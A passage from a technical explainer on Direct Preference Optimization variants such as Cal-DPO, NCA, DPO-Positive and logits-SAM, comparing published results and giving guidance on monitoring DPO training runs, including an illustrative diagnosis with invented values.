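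For datasets with ratings, *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) describes an alternative called Distilled DPO, which uses a squared loss to fit the difference between two log-ratios to the difference between the observed ratings. This keeps the strength of the preference, but the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios and does not constrain their absolute level.

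The other gap exists even with true rewards. In the derivation of DPO, the best model's log-ratio is r/β − log Z(x), but Cal-DPO's definition of calibration omits log Z(x). Suppose that β is 0.1 and that the reference model gives half of its probability to responses with a reward of 1/2 and half to responses with a reward of −1/2. Cal-DPO's targets of +5 and −5 would make every good response 148 times as likely, which is impossible because those responses already hold half of the probability. Here log Z(x) is 4.31, so the correct log-ratios are +0.69 and −9.31. Cal-DPO's targets have the correct margin of 10, but both are too high by 4.31.

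This also contradicts the claim about a shared best model. If there are only two possible answers in this example, the RLHF optimum gives the worse one a probability of 0.005%, while the minimum of Cal-DPO's idealised loss gives it 0.33%. Minimising an upper bound does not always minimise the quantity it bounds. The difference is harmless in this case, but log Z(x) varies between prompts, so a single pair of targets can't be right for every prompt.

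In a real dataset, the model can usually meet the target of +5 because a particular text of several hundred tokens starts with a tiny probability. The model then favours that exact wording over other answers that may be just as good.

### Xiao and colleagues' experiments

The main experiment trained Zephyr-7B, a supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, on UltraFeedback. The table gives percentage scores on IFEval, two sets of mathematics problems and ARC (a set of school science questions). CPO combines a DPO-style loss that uses no reference model with a term that raises the likelihood of chosen responses.

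| Training | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 28.13 | 2.04 | 58.28 |
| DPO | 10.49 | 21.76 | 1.36 | 61.26 |
| IPO | 11.52 | 27.14 | 1.25 | 60.84 |
| Hinge loss (SLiC) | 12.45 | 33.74 | 1.38 | 55.38 |
| CPO | 13.32 | 33.06 | 2.15 | 57.00 |
| Cal-DPO | 21.72 | 34.87 | 2.42 | 63.23 |

DPO lowered the model's GSM8K score, while Cal-DPO raised it. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to the falling likelihood of chosen responses under DPO, which matters most in mathematics, where the chosen response is often the correct solution. The hinge loss complicates this explanation, because its GSM8K score is within about a point of Cal-DPO's even though it is shift invariant and has no calibration term. The large gain on IFEval is stronger evidence for the calibration term, though the table doesn't report variation between runs.

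The reward curves show the expected effect on reward levels. On UltraFeedback and on Reddit summaries, the implicit rewards of chosen responses fell below zero under DPO but rose and stayed positive under Cal-DPO. Rejected rewards fell and margins kept growing under both losses.

The margins grew despite Cal-DPO's finite target because β was small. Xiao and colleagues searched values from 0.001 to 0.1 and report in their appendix that they used 0.001 in the experiments. This sets a target margin of 1,000, so the runs probably ended far short of it. The curves are evidence that Cal-DPO keeps the scores of chosen responses from falling, but they don't test whether its scores eventually settle. Cal-DPO should be most stable with large values of β, which set a smaller target margin. In a separate sweep, however, smaller values usually worked better, and large ones kept the model too close to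 the reference.

Xiao and colleagues also trained Pythia-2.8B on human preferences and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the starting model. On Reddit summaries, Cal-DPO won 75.6% of comparisons, DPO 71.2% and CPO 73.1%. On Anthropic's dialogues, Cal-DPO won 73.5%, DPO 69.3% and CPO 72.3%. Against the chosen responses in the data, Cal-DPO's win rate was higher than CPO's by 0.5 points on summaries and 1.2 points on dialogues. Some of the DPO answers in the appendix repeat the same sentence many times, a common sign of too much training. The DPO baseline may therefore have been weak, although they report tuning every baseline thoroughly.

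Adding the calibration term to IPO and to the hinge loss also improved their results on the dialogues. For IPO, a higher target margin may have helped as much as the control over the level. In the paper's notation, IPO's target margin is 1/(2β) and the calibration term's is 1/β, so the combined loss settles at 2/(3β). At β = 0.1, this raises the target from 5 to 6.7. Running plain IPO with the higher target would separate the two effects.

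### Controlling only the chosen response

NCA, which Chen and colleagues proposed alongside InfoNCA, starts from a different question. Given one response, did the best possible model write it, or did the reference model? For a pair with implicit rewards a (chosen) and b (rejected), the loss is

loss = −log σ(a) − ½ log σ(−a) − ½ log σ(−b)

At β = 1, this is the MIO loss of Lv and colleagues. The chosen response therefore has a finite target, a = log 2, but the rejected response and the margin do not.

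The derivation of NCA keeps the log Z(x) term that Cal-DPO drops. At β = 1, its target log-ratio for the chosen response is +0.69, the correct value in the example above. In practice, Chen and colleagues multiply the log-ratio by β, as in DPO, which changes the target to 0.69/β. At β = 0.1, the chosen response therefore has to become 1,024 times as likely instead of twice as likely.

"Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards" compares NCA with DPO on UltraInteract, a set of paired solutions to reasoning problems. The average score covers eight benchmarks, including HumanEval, which tests programming, and GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K.

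| Model | Training | HumanEval | GSM-Plus | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | none | 28.1 | 28.5 | 5.8 | 24.5 |
| | DPO | 31.7 | 12.1 | 6.4 | 25.5 |
| | NCA | 26.8 | 32.3 | 11.7 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | none | 61.0 | 57.6 | 40.1 | 56.3 |
| | DPO | 47.6 | 55.8 | 35.3 | 50.1 |
| | NCA | 62.8 | 61.5 | 41.6 | 57.9 |

The likelihood of chosen responses fell under DPO and rose under NCA. Part of the smaller model's 11.2-point average gain under NCA may come from imitating UltraInteract's chosen solutions, since it had not gone through supervised fine-tuning on them. The larger model had already been fine-tuned on those solutions, and NCA raised its average by only 1.6 points. NCA helped the larger model mainly by avoiding the damage that DPO did. Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for mathematics and programming, where the dataset contains correct answers worth copying,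 and suggest that DPO may suit general instructions better. They also found that DPO sometimes collapsed at certain settings of β, while NCA did not.

DPO+NLL is the simplest remedy for the fall in the chosen response's probability. It adds a negative log-likelihood term, weighted by α, which is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. α is hard to choose. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that a small α fails to stop the fall, while an α large enough to stop it makes the added term dominate the update and moves the model away from the reference.

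The earlier example of displacement shows why no fixed α works well. In that example, the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities had lengths of 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.8 between them. The chosen response stops falling once α reaches 0.6 times DPO's push, and the rejected response starts to rise once α passes 1.5 times that push. To avoid both problems at β = 0.1 and a margin of zero, α must lie between 0.03 and 0.075. At a margin of 30, DPO's push is weaker and the range is 0.003 to 0.007. An α of 0.03 is just enough to stop the chosen response falling at the start, but at a margin of 30 it raises the rejected response faster than the chosen one, so the margin shrinks. Real gradients change during training, but a constant α still doesn't adjust as DPO's push fades.

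Some implementations average the likelihood term over tokens but sum DPO's log-ratios, which makes the likelihood term relatively weak. For a chosen response of 300 tokens, α = 1 then gives each token's log-probability a weight of only about 0.003 in that term.

DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a penalty only when the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference model. As Pang and colleagues print it, the loss is

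loss = −log σ( β( u − v − λ max(0, −u) ) )

When u is negative, the expression inside the sigmoid becomes β((1 + λ)u − v), so the gradient weights the chosen response 1 + λ times as heavily as the rejected one. When u is positive, the loss is ordinary DPO. With the gradients above, λ must be at least 0.6 to stop the chosen response's probability from falling. Because the penalty is inside the sigmoid, its gradient shrinks along with DPO's, and the balance between the two responses doesn't shift as it does with a fixed α.

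The penalty discourages a fall in the chosen response's probability but doesn't prevent it. With λ = 5, a log-ratio of −10 for the chosen response and −100 for the rejected one gives a loss of only 0.018, because the rejected response has fallen more than six times as far. DPO-Positive also has no finite target for the margin, and it can't correct problems in the data. Gopalan and colleagues tested it on three artificial responses with very uneven numbers of comparisons (5, 5 and 50). It ranked the responses in the wrong order, as DPO and IPO did, and ended at the same policy as IPO.

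### Rebalancing the two gradients

The three losses above all change the ratio between the push on the chosen response and the push on the rejected one. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out what this ratio should be. Let d_c be the upward push on the chosen log-probability, d_r the downward push on the rejected one, and ρ the cosine between their gradients g_c and g_r. When d_c, d_r and ρ are all positive, a small step of gradient descent lowers the rejected response without lowering the chosen one if

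ρ |g_r| / |g_c| ≤ d_c / d_r ≤ |g_r| / ( ρ |g_c| )

Below this range, which they call the disentanglement band, both responses lose probability. Above it, both gain. With the gradients from the example, the band runs from 1.6 to 2.5. DPO's ratio is always 1, so both responses lose probability. In the running example, Cal-DPO at β = 0.001 has a ratio of 1,020/920, or about 1.1, which would also be too low for these gradients.

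The band narrows as the two gradients become more alike. Its upper edge is 1/ρ² times its lower edge, a factor of 1.56 for ρ = 0.8 but only 1.02 for ρ = 0.99. When the two responses are nearly identical, there is almost no room to lower the likelihood of one while preserving that of the other. If ρ is zero or negative, the conflict disappears.

Their remedy, reward calibration, aims for the middle of the band, where d_c/d_r equals |g_r|/|g_c|. It involves no explicit reward, despite its name. It modifies an existing loss by multiplying the gradient through the chosen log-probability by a factor and dividing the gradient through the rejected log-probability by the same factor. It uses detached quantities to keep the loss value unchanged. For DPO in the example, the factor is √2, and one step has the following effect.

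| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.60 | −2.40 | +1.80 |
| DPO with the wrapper | +0.28 | −0.57 | +0.85 |

The chosen response now gains probability, and the margin grows less than half as fast. The wrapper doesn't give DPO a finite target, because it changes the strength of each push but never its sign. It also doesn't specifically pull a chosen response that has already lost probability back towards its reference value, because the band depends on the gradients and not on how much probability the response has lost.

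The condition also applies to each pair's own update, but the practical version uses averages. Computing both full gradients for every pair would be slow, so the code computes them only for the model's output layer or its last trained adapter layers, and smooths the ratios over many steps. A pair with unusual gradients can still fall outside its band. The factor contains the square root of the ratio of pushes, which has no real value if the loss pushes both responses in the same direction, as Cal-DPO does in the running example at β = 0.1.

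Measurements during training fit the theory reasonably well. On Pythia-2.8B, DPO and IPO often lowered the likelihood of both responses. CPO, with its fixed likelihood term, tended towards the upper edge of the band or beyond it, and the likelihood of both responses rose. With the wrapper, training more often lowered the likelihood of only the rejected response. The wrapper added little training time, with Mistral 7B taking about 11.4 hours instead of 11.

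The wrapper mostly had little effect on quality. Across six benchmarks, it raised DPO's average by 0.5 points on Qwen2.5-7B and left SimPO's on Mistral 7B practically unchanged. The exceptions were two runs on Mistral 7B, where the average rose from 24.3 to 36.4 for DPO and from 16.5 to 36.3 for DDRO, a loss with a separate term for each response. Chen, Wu and colleagues interpret both gains as rescues of weak runs, but an error in the evaluation could account for much of DPO's gain. Without the wrapper, DPO's results on MMLU-Pro, BBH and ARC match DDRO's to two decimal places. The DDRO model had collapsed and solved no GSM8K problems, yet the DPO model solved 37.6% of them, which is about as many as the healthy models and more than a collapsed model should be able to solve.

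The next table applies all of these methods to the running example with β = 0.1. It uses α = 0.03 for DPO+NLL and λ = 5 for DPO-Positive. For the wrapper, it assumes that the rejected gradient is twice as long as the chosen one.

| Method | Push on chosen | Push on rejected | Target for chosen log-ratio | Target for margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.0047 | −0.0047 | none | none |
| Cal-DPO | +30 | +70 | 5 | 10 |
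| NCA | +0.060 | −0.0009 | 6.9 | none |
| DPO+NLL | +0.035 | −0.0047 | none, rises to its limit | none |
| DPO-Positive | +0.53 | −0.088 | none, resists falling below 0 | none |
| DPO with the wrapper | +0.0067 | −0.0034 | none | none |

### Independent comparisons

Later tests by other groups have been less favourable to Cal-DPO. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) tested it and DPO-Positive on about 100,000 pairs from the Magpie dataset, for up to five epochs and with many settings. DPO-Positive increased the margin less than DPO did, which is a predictable effect of its penalty. Cal-DPO did not reliably prevent the fall in chosen likelihood, which is more surprising but would make sense if β was small.

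Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| DPO | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| Cal-DPO | 4.56% | 7.45% |
| DPO+NLL | 4.25% | 8.45% |
| DPO-Positive | 4.53% | 4.04% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses | 0.27% | 1.74% |

All three methods that keep the chosen response's likelihood from falling did much worse than DPO. This conflicts with Xiao and colleagues, who found that Cal-DPO beat DPO on the same benchmark with Zephyr-7B. Pang and colleagues describe applying Cal-DPO's loss directly, so they may not have tuned it. The choice of data may also explain the result. The last row shows that imitating UltraFeedback's chosen responses made the model far worse in their setup, which puts any loss that pulls the model towards those responses at a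 disadvantage. Raising the likelihood of chosen responses helps only if they are better than what the model already writes.

MixDPO uses the likelihood term selectively. It first trains with DPO on pairs whose ratings clearly differ, then switches to supervised fine-tuning on the 7,387 pairs whose ratings differ by less than half a point. MixDPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.4%.

Results in mathematics are closer to what Xiao and colleagues reported. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 20 variants of DPO, five runs each, on pairs of the model's own solutions to GSM8K problems. DPO-Positive scored 53.6%, Cal-DPO 52.2% and DPO 49.8%. Neither gain over DPO was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With five runs per method and a standard deviation of about two points, the test could easily have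 missed a real gain of this size.

Li also describes Cal-DPO's training as pathological because its final loss was between 10 and 45. But that range may be healthy, because a Cal-DPO loss can only be interpreted relative to its starting value, which depends on β. At β = 0.1, the value listed for DPO and IPO, the published Cal-DPO loss starts at 50.7 (two squares of 25 plus log 2), so a final value of 10 to 45 would mean the loss had fallen. At β = 0.001, it would start at about 500,000.

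A steady chosen reward doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied length-normalised DPO with a supervised term. The chosen reward stayed flat throughout training, but the model still got worse at tasks that the training didn't target. The study had no run without the supervised term, so the decline might have been larger without it.

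## Setting up and monitoring a training run

DPO has no finite target for the margin, but it still produces good models because most runs end before the margin grows too large. How much it grows depends on the learning rate, β, the number of epochs, the batch size, the data and the number format of the weights.

### How far a run can travel

AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, even after the DPO gradients have become small. The sum of the learning rates over all steps is therefore a rough upper limit on how far any weight can move. Most weights move much less, because successive steps partly cancel.

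The sum of the learning rates over all training steps doubles if the learning rate or the number of epochs is doubled. Doubling the batch size halves the sum because the same data then take half as many steps. A learning rate that falls linearly to zero gives half the sum of a constant rate with the same starting value.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, includes a full DPO recipe. All three runs in the table used one epoch, batches of 128 pairs, β = 5, and a learning rate that rose during the first 10% of training and then decayed linearly. The last two rows follow from these settings, assuming the learning rate decayed to zero.

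| | 7B Think | 32B Think | 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 150,000 | 200,000 | 260,000 |
| Peak learning rate | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Steps | 1,170 | 1,560 | 2,030 |
| Sum of learning rates | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.001 |

These learning rates are very low. For the two 7B models, they are 625 and 80 times lower than the rates used in supervised fine-tuning.

The loss is DPO's, with each log-ratio divided by the length of its response, so β = 5 on a 200-token response corresponds to β = 0.025 in plain DPO. In the running example, with 300 tokens in the chosen response and 200 in the rejected one, this loss would still push with 61% of its initial strength, compared with 9% for plain DPO at β = 0.1. The recipe therefore depends on the run ending in time. The Olmo team tuned two settings, the learning rate and the number of pairs. Their method for building pairs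 comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which also used one epoch and length normalisation but tuned the learning rate and β.

A learning rate that suits one loss may not suit another. The baselines in *GAW-PO* mostly follow the Olmo 3 Instruct recipe, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. KTO needed half that rate because higher rates degrade its training. SimPO did not learn at all at the lower rate.

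β matters more the longer a run lasts. *GroupDPO* (2026), which trains on several responses per prompt, reports average maths scores for the 7B Olmo 3 model at an earlier checkpoint and at the last one, 1139.

| β | Supervised term | Earlier checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 38.2 (at 200) | 0.0 |
| 2 | weight 1 | 50.6 (at 500) | 46.5 |
| 5 | weight 1 | 50.7 (at 600) | 47.2 |
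| 10 | weight 1 | 51.2 (at 600) | 50.4 |
| 15 | weight 1 | 51.1 (at 1100) | 49.6 |

Without the supervised term, the model still worked at checkpoint 200 but ended up solving no problems on any of six tests. With the term, a higher β mostly reduced the late decline. The last row shows a drop of 1.5 points in only 39 steps, so differences of that size are probably noise.

The preference data determine how training changes the model, and so how long it is worth training. Further supervised fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3 32B made the Olmo 3 Think model worse, but pairing such answers with much worse ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model gave a useful training signal. In tests on an Instruct model, pairs of uniformly good answers raised the average benchmark score from 51.9 to 55.4. Adding weaker models to the pool that generated answers, and always using the worst answer as the rejected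 one, raised it to 57.4.

### Numerical precision

Rounding can discard weight updates without anyone noticing when the weights are stored in bfloat16, which keeps only two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.000001 leaves the weight unchanged. Keeping a master copy of the weights in single precision usually prevents this, because small updates can accumulate there. This copy is often missing when a model is loaded in bfloat16 and passed to a standard trainer.

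Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured how far the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved with and without a master copy. Without one, 99% of the weights never changed at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, about 90% at 5 × 10⁻⁶, and 36% to 46% at 5 × 10⁻⁵. With one, the model moved 1.5 to 14 times as far at the two lower rates. At the learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸ used for Olmo 3 7B Think, the same rounding rule would freeze every weight larger than about 0.00004.

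A loss can therefore look stable only because rounding has frozen most of the model. Adding a master copy of the weights later makes the same settings change the model much more. Rounding the finished model for storage is far less harmful. When Shiromani did this to a DPO-trained model, 48% of the weights returned to their starting values, but an estimate of how strongly the update affected the model's outputs changed by only 3%.

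The distance a model's weights move during training is reproducible if the precision and the recipe are fixed. Shiromani re-ran the published DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B twice, with the data in different orders. The released model's weights had moved about 0.085% of their size from the starting point, and both re-runs ended within 1% of that distance.

KL divergence is worth measuring directly, because the distance between two sets of weights doesn't determine how differently the models behave. With the OLMo 2 loss and data, training with batches of 128 changed the outputs about 4.5 times as much as training with batches of 8 at the same weight distance, as measured by estimated KL divergence. With the plain DPO loss on a smaller model, batch size made no such difference.

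### Over-optimisation

The best-known evidence that DPO runs can overoptimise comes from Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and the hinge loss, each at seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

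For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. In the runs with the weakest KL constraint, the win rate usually peaked within the first quarter of the single training epoch. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference and deteriorated soonest. IPO stayed closer to the reference and deteriorated less, as its finite target would suggest. At 6.9 billion parameters, it hardly deteriorated.

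They fitted the win rates with a formula from earlier work on RLHF. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and constants a and b fitted to the data, it is

d (a − b log d)

The fitted curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). A parabola in d fitted about equally well, so the results support a curve that rises and then falls, but not this particular formula.

The win rate followed a similar hump as the log-ratios of chosen responses fell, so a fall alone is no reason to stop.

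Later work accepts that the hump exists and tries to flatten it. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes KL divergence as a budget that training uses up, and reweights the training examples to get more from it. It also cites evidence that training on fresh responses from the model improves the trade-off but doesn't remove the problem. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead adapts the strength of the KL penalty during training.

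In *Olmo 3*, the best stopping point depended on the task. Scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles stopped improving after 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while scores on a mathematics competition were still rising when the others began to fall.

### Why common selection measures mislead

Reward accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. It takes little compute, and many people use it to select a checkpoint. But Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between reward accuracy and win rate for DPO or the hinge loss. They found a weak one for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The loss predicted win rate no better.

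Accuracy depends only on whether the margin between two fixed texts is positive, so it doesn't measure the quality of what the model itself writes, which may resemble neither text. In an example from Rafailov and colleagues, a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one judgement that A beats B and one that B beats A. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B have equal log-ratios. If the reference model assigns A and B equal probability, a model can reach this minimum by giving each of them half of the probability, or by giving almost all of it to C, which nobody rated, and splitting the rest equally between A and B.

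Win rates and benchmarks can also mislead, partly because of answer length. In the unfiltered Olmo 3 data, the chosen answer was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one in about a fifth of pairs. Models trained on such pairs learn to write longer answers, which many judges favour. The Olmo team therefore limited the difference to 100 tokens in chat data. The resulting model scored lower on mathematics, but people who tried it almost always preferred it, and it was stronger after reinforcement learning.

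### What to log

These measurements cover most of the failures described so far:

- The log-ratios of chosen and rejected responses, logged separately, and the margin, all on held-out pairs as well as training pairs.
- The gradient norm before clipping. If it rises while the loss falls, the rejected responses may have become so improbable that their gradients dominate.
- The KL divergence from the reference model and the average response length, both measured on the model's own answers to a fixed set of prompts.
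- A length-controlled win rate on held-out prompts, and a sample of answers for someone to read.
- Benchmarks of abilities that the preference data don't target.

The best checkpoint may come early, so it makes sense to save at least four in the first epoch.

Some benchmark scores vary more than others when the same model is evaluated repeatedly. *Olmo 3* reports standard deviations of 1.2 points for AlpacaEval, 0.9 for IFEval, 0.3 for MATH and 0.2 for MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A one-point drop is therefore a warning on MMLU but could be chance on AlpacaEval. Even a successful run usually lowers some scores. DPO raised the 7B Instruct model's score from 65.1 to 79.6 on MATH and from 21.8 to 43.3 on AlpacaEval, but lowered it from 20.0 to 18.8 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

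| Pattern | Likely cause | Test | First change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss stays near 0.693 and margin near 0 | steps too small, or lost to rounding | count the weights that have not changed at all | add a single-precision master copy, then raise the learning rate |
| Both log-ratios fall, quality rises | harmless displacement | read samples, check paraphrases of chosen answers | none |
| Both log-ratios fall, margin grows, quality falls | too much distance travelled | repeat the run with a smaller sum of learning rates | lower the learning rate or stop earlier |
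| Both log-ratios fall early, refusals or correct answers disappear | pairs of very similar responses | retrain without the most similar pairs | filter the data, or gate the rejected gradient |
| Both log-ratios rise, margin stays flat | supervised or calibration term too strong | short run with the term removed | reduce its weight |
| Answers get longer, raw win rate rises, length-controlled win rate doesn't | length bias in the data | compare chosen and rejected lengths | limit the length difference |
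| Training loss falls, held-out loss rises | memorised pairs | compare margins on seen and unseen pairs | train for one epoch |

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Changing the optimiser can also limit the damage. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights where the loss stays low even if they change slightly. At each step, it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This normally doubles the computation per step.

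*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses logits-SAM, a version of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) that perturbs only the output layer, which holds 4.6% of the weights in Pythia-2.8B and 1.8% in Mistral 7B. Logits-SAM lengthened training by 2% to 3%, whereas full SAM ran out of memory on the same hardware.

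They explain the benefit with a classifier whose inputs to the last layer are fixed. The error is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct label. It splits into components along directions with different curvature λ, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes. One step multiplies each component by approximately

1 − s ( λ + rλ² )

where s is the step size and r is proportional to ρ. Ordinary gradient descent has r = 0. For a rejected response, training climbs the loss instead of descending it, so s is negative and the error grows, fastest where the curvature is high. This growth produces the squeezing effect. Giving r the same sign as s slows it.

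With s = −0.1 and a curvature of λ = 0.5, the maximum here, ordinary gradient descent multiplies the error by 1.05 at each step. With r = −0.4, the factor is 1.04, so the error grows 20% more slowly. At λ = 0.1, it grows only 4% more slowly. In DPO code, the loss already includes the minus sign on the rejected response, so a single positive ρ works for both responses.

Logits-SAM changes the path that training takes but not the DPO loss, which still has no finite target. In Luo and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, Logits-SAM raised the probability of chosen responses, slowed the fall in the probability of rejected ones, and stopped the model's most likely responses from gaining probability.

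The next table compares DPO with and without logits-SAM. All values are percentages.

| Model | Test | DPO | DPO with logits-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | dialogues, win rate against starting model | 70.5 | 72.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | dialogues, win rate against chosen responses | 56.4 | 60.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | summaries, win rate against starting model | 84.2 | 89.6 |
| Pythia-2.8B | summaries, win rate against chosen responses | 34.8 | 36.6 |
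| Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 13.1 | 13.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Arena-Hard | 19.0 | 23.1 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | refusals of unsafe test prompts | 70.8 | 75.4 |

It also improved the hinge loss and CPO on every test of the Pythia and Mistral models.

The results for logits-SAM are promising but depend on ρ. It improved all four Pythia win rates over plain DPO only at ρ = 10⁻⁴. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻³, two of the four fell below plain DPO's. Luo and colleagues tuned ρ for logits-SAM but kept the baseline's standard settings, so part of the gain may come from trying more configurations.

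The refusal test was also milder than the experiment by Razin and colleagues that it was modelled on. Plain DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate on training prompts by only 3.5 points, far less than in their experiment, so logits-SAM had a smaller drop to prevent. Logits-SAM worked best when combined with their filter for similar pairs, reaching a refusal rate of 87.7% on test prompts, compared with 78.5% for the filter alone.

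### A worked diagnosis

The values below are invented for illustration. A 7-billion-parameter model trains with DPO at β = 0.1 for two epochs on 60,000 preference pairs, in batches of 128. The run uses a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and keeps a single-precision master copy of the weights. The rewards and reward accuracy are for held-out pairs.

| Logged value | Step 0 | Step 120 | Step 470 | Step 940 |
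|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.693 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| rewards/chosen | 0 | −0.1 | −1.5 | −6.0 |
| rewards/rejected | 0 | −0.6 | −3.3 | −10.5 |
| Reward accuracy | – | 69% | 73% | 74% |
| Gradient norm | 20 | 18 | 24 | 41 |
| Response length, tokens | 300 | 320 | 410 | 560 |
| Length-controlled win rate against start | 50% | 61% | 55% | 42% |
| GSM8K | 62 | 62 | 57 | 46 |

The best checkpoint is at step 120, about a quarter of the way through the first epoch. Choosing by loss or reward accuracy would select the last checkpoint, which is worse than the starting model.

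Dividing the rewards by β gives a margin of 5 at step 120 and 45 at step 940. Accuracy rose by only five points in that time, so most of the extra margin probably came from pairs that the model already ranked correctly. The chosen log-ratio fell from −1 to −60, and the gradient norm more than doubled while the loss kept falling. Longer answers suggest some length bias, but it can't be the whole problem, because the win rate is corrected for length and the GSM8K score also fell. The most likely cause is that the run continued for too long.

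The sum of the learning rates supports this. It was 0.0006 at step 120, had passed the total for Olmo 3 7B Instruct by about step 200, and reached 0.0047 by the end of the run, nearly five times that model's total. The comparison is rough because the losses and data differ.

A good test is to train for one epoch with a peak learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ that decays linearly to zero. The learning rate summed over all steps is again about 0.0006, but the model sees all the data instead of a quarter of it. If the win rate ends at 61% or higher, distance was the cause, and the new settings also fix the problem. If the win rate peaks early and falls again, the next likely cause is the data, and the most similar pairs are the first to remove.

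Switching to a loss with a finite target would probably not have saved this run. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 sets the target for "rewards/margins" at 2.2, but the best checkpoint had a margin of 0.5, and the win rate had already dropped six points by the time the margin reached 1.8. Lowering the target to 0.5 would require ε = 0.38, which assumes that more than a third of the labels are wrong.
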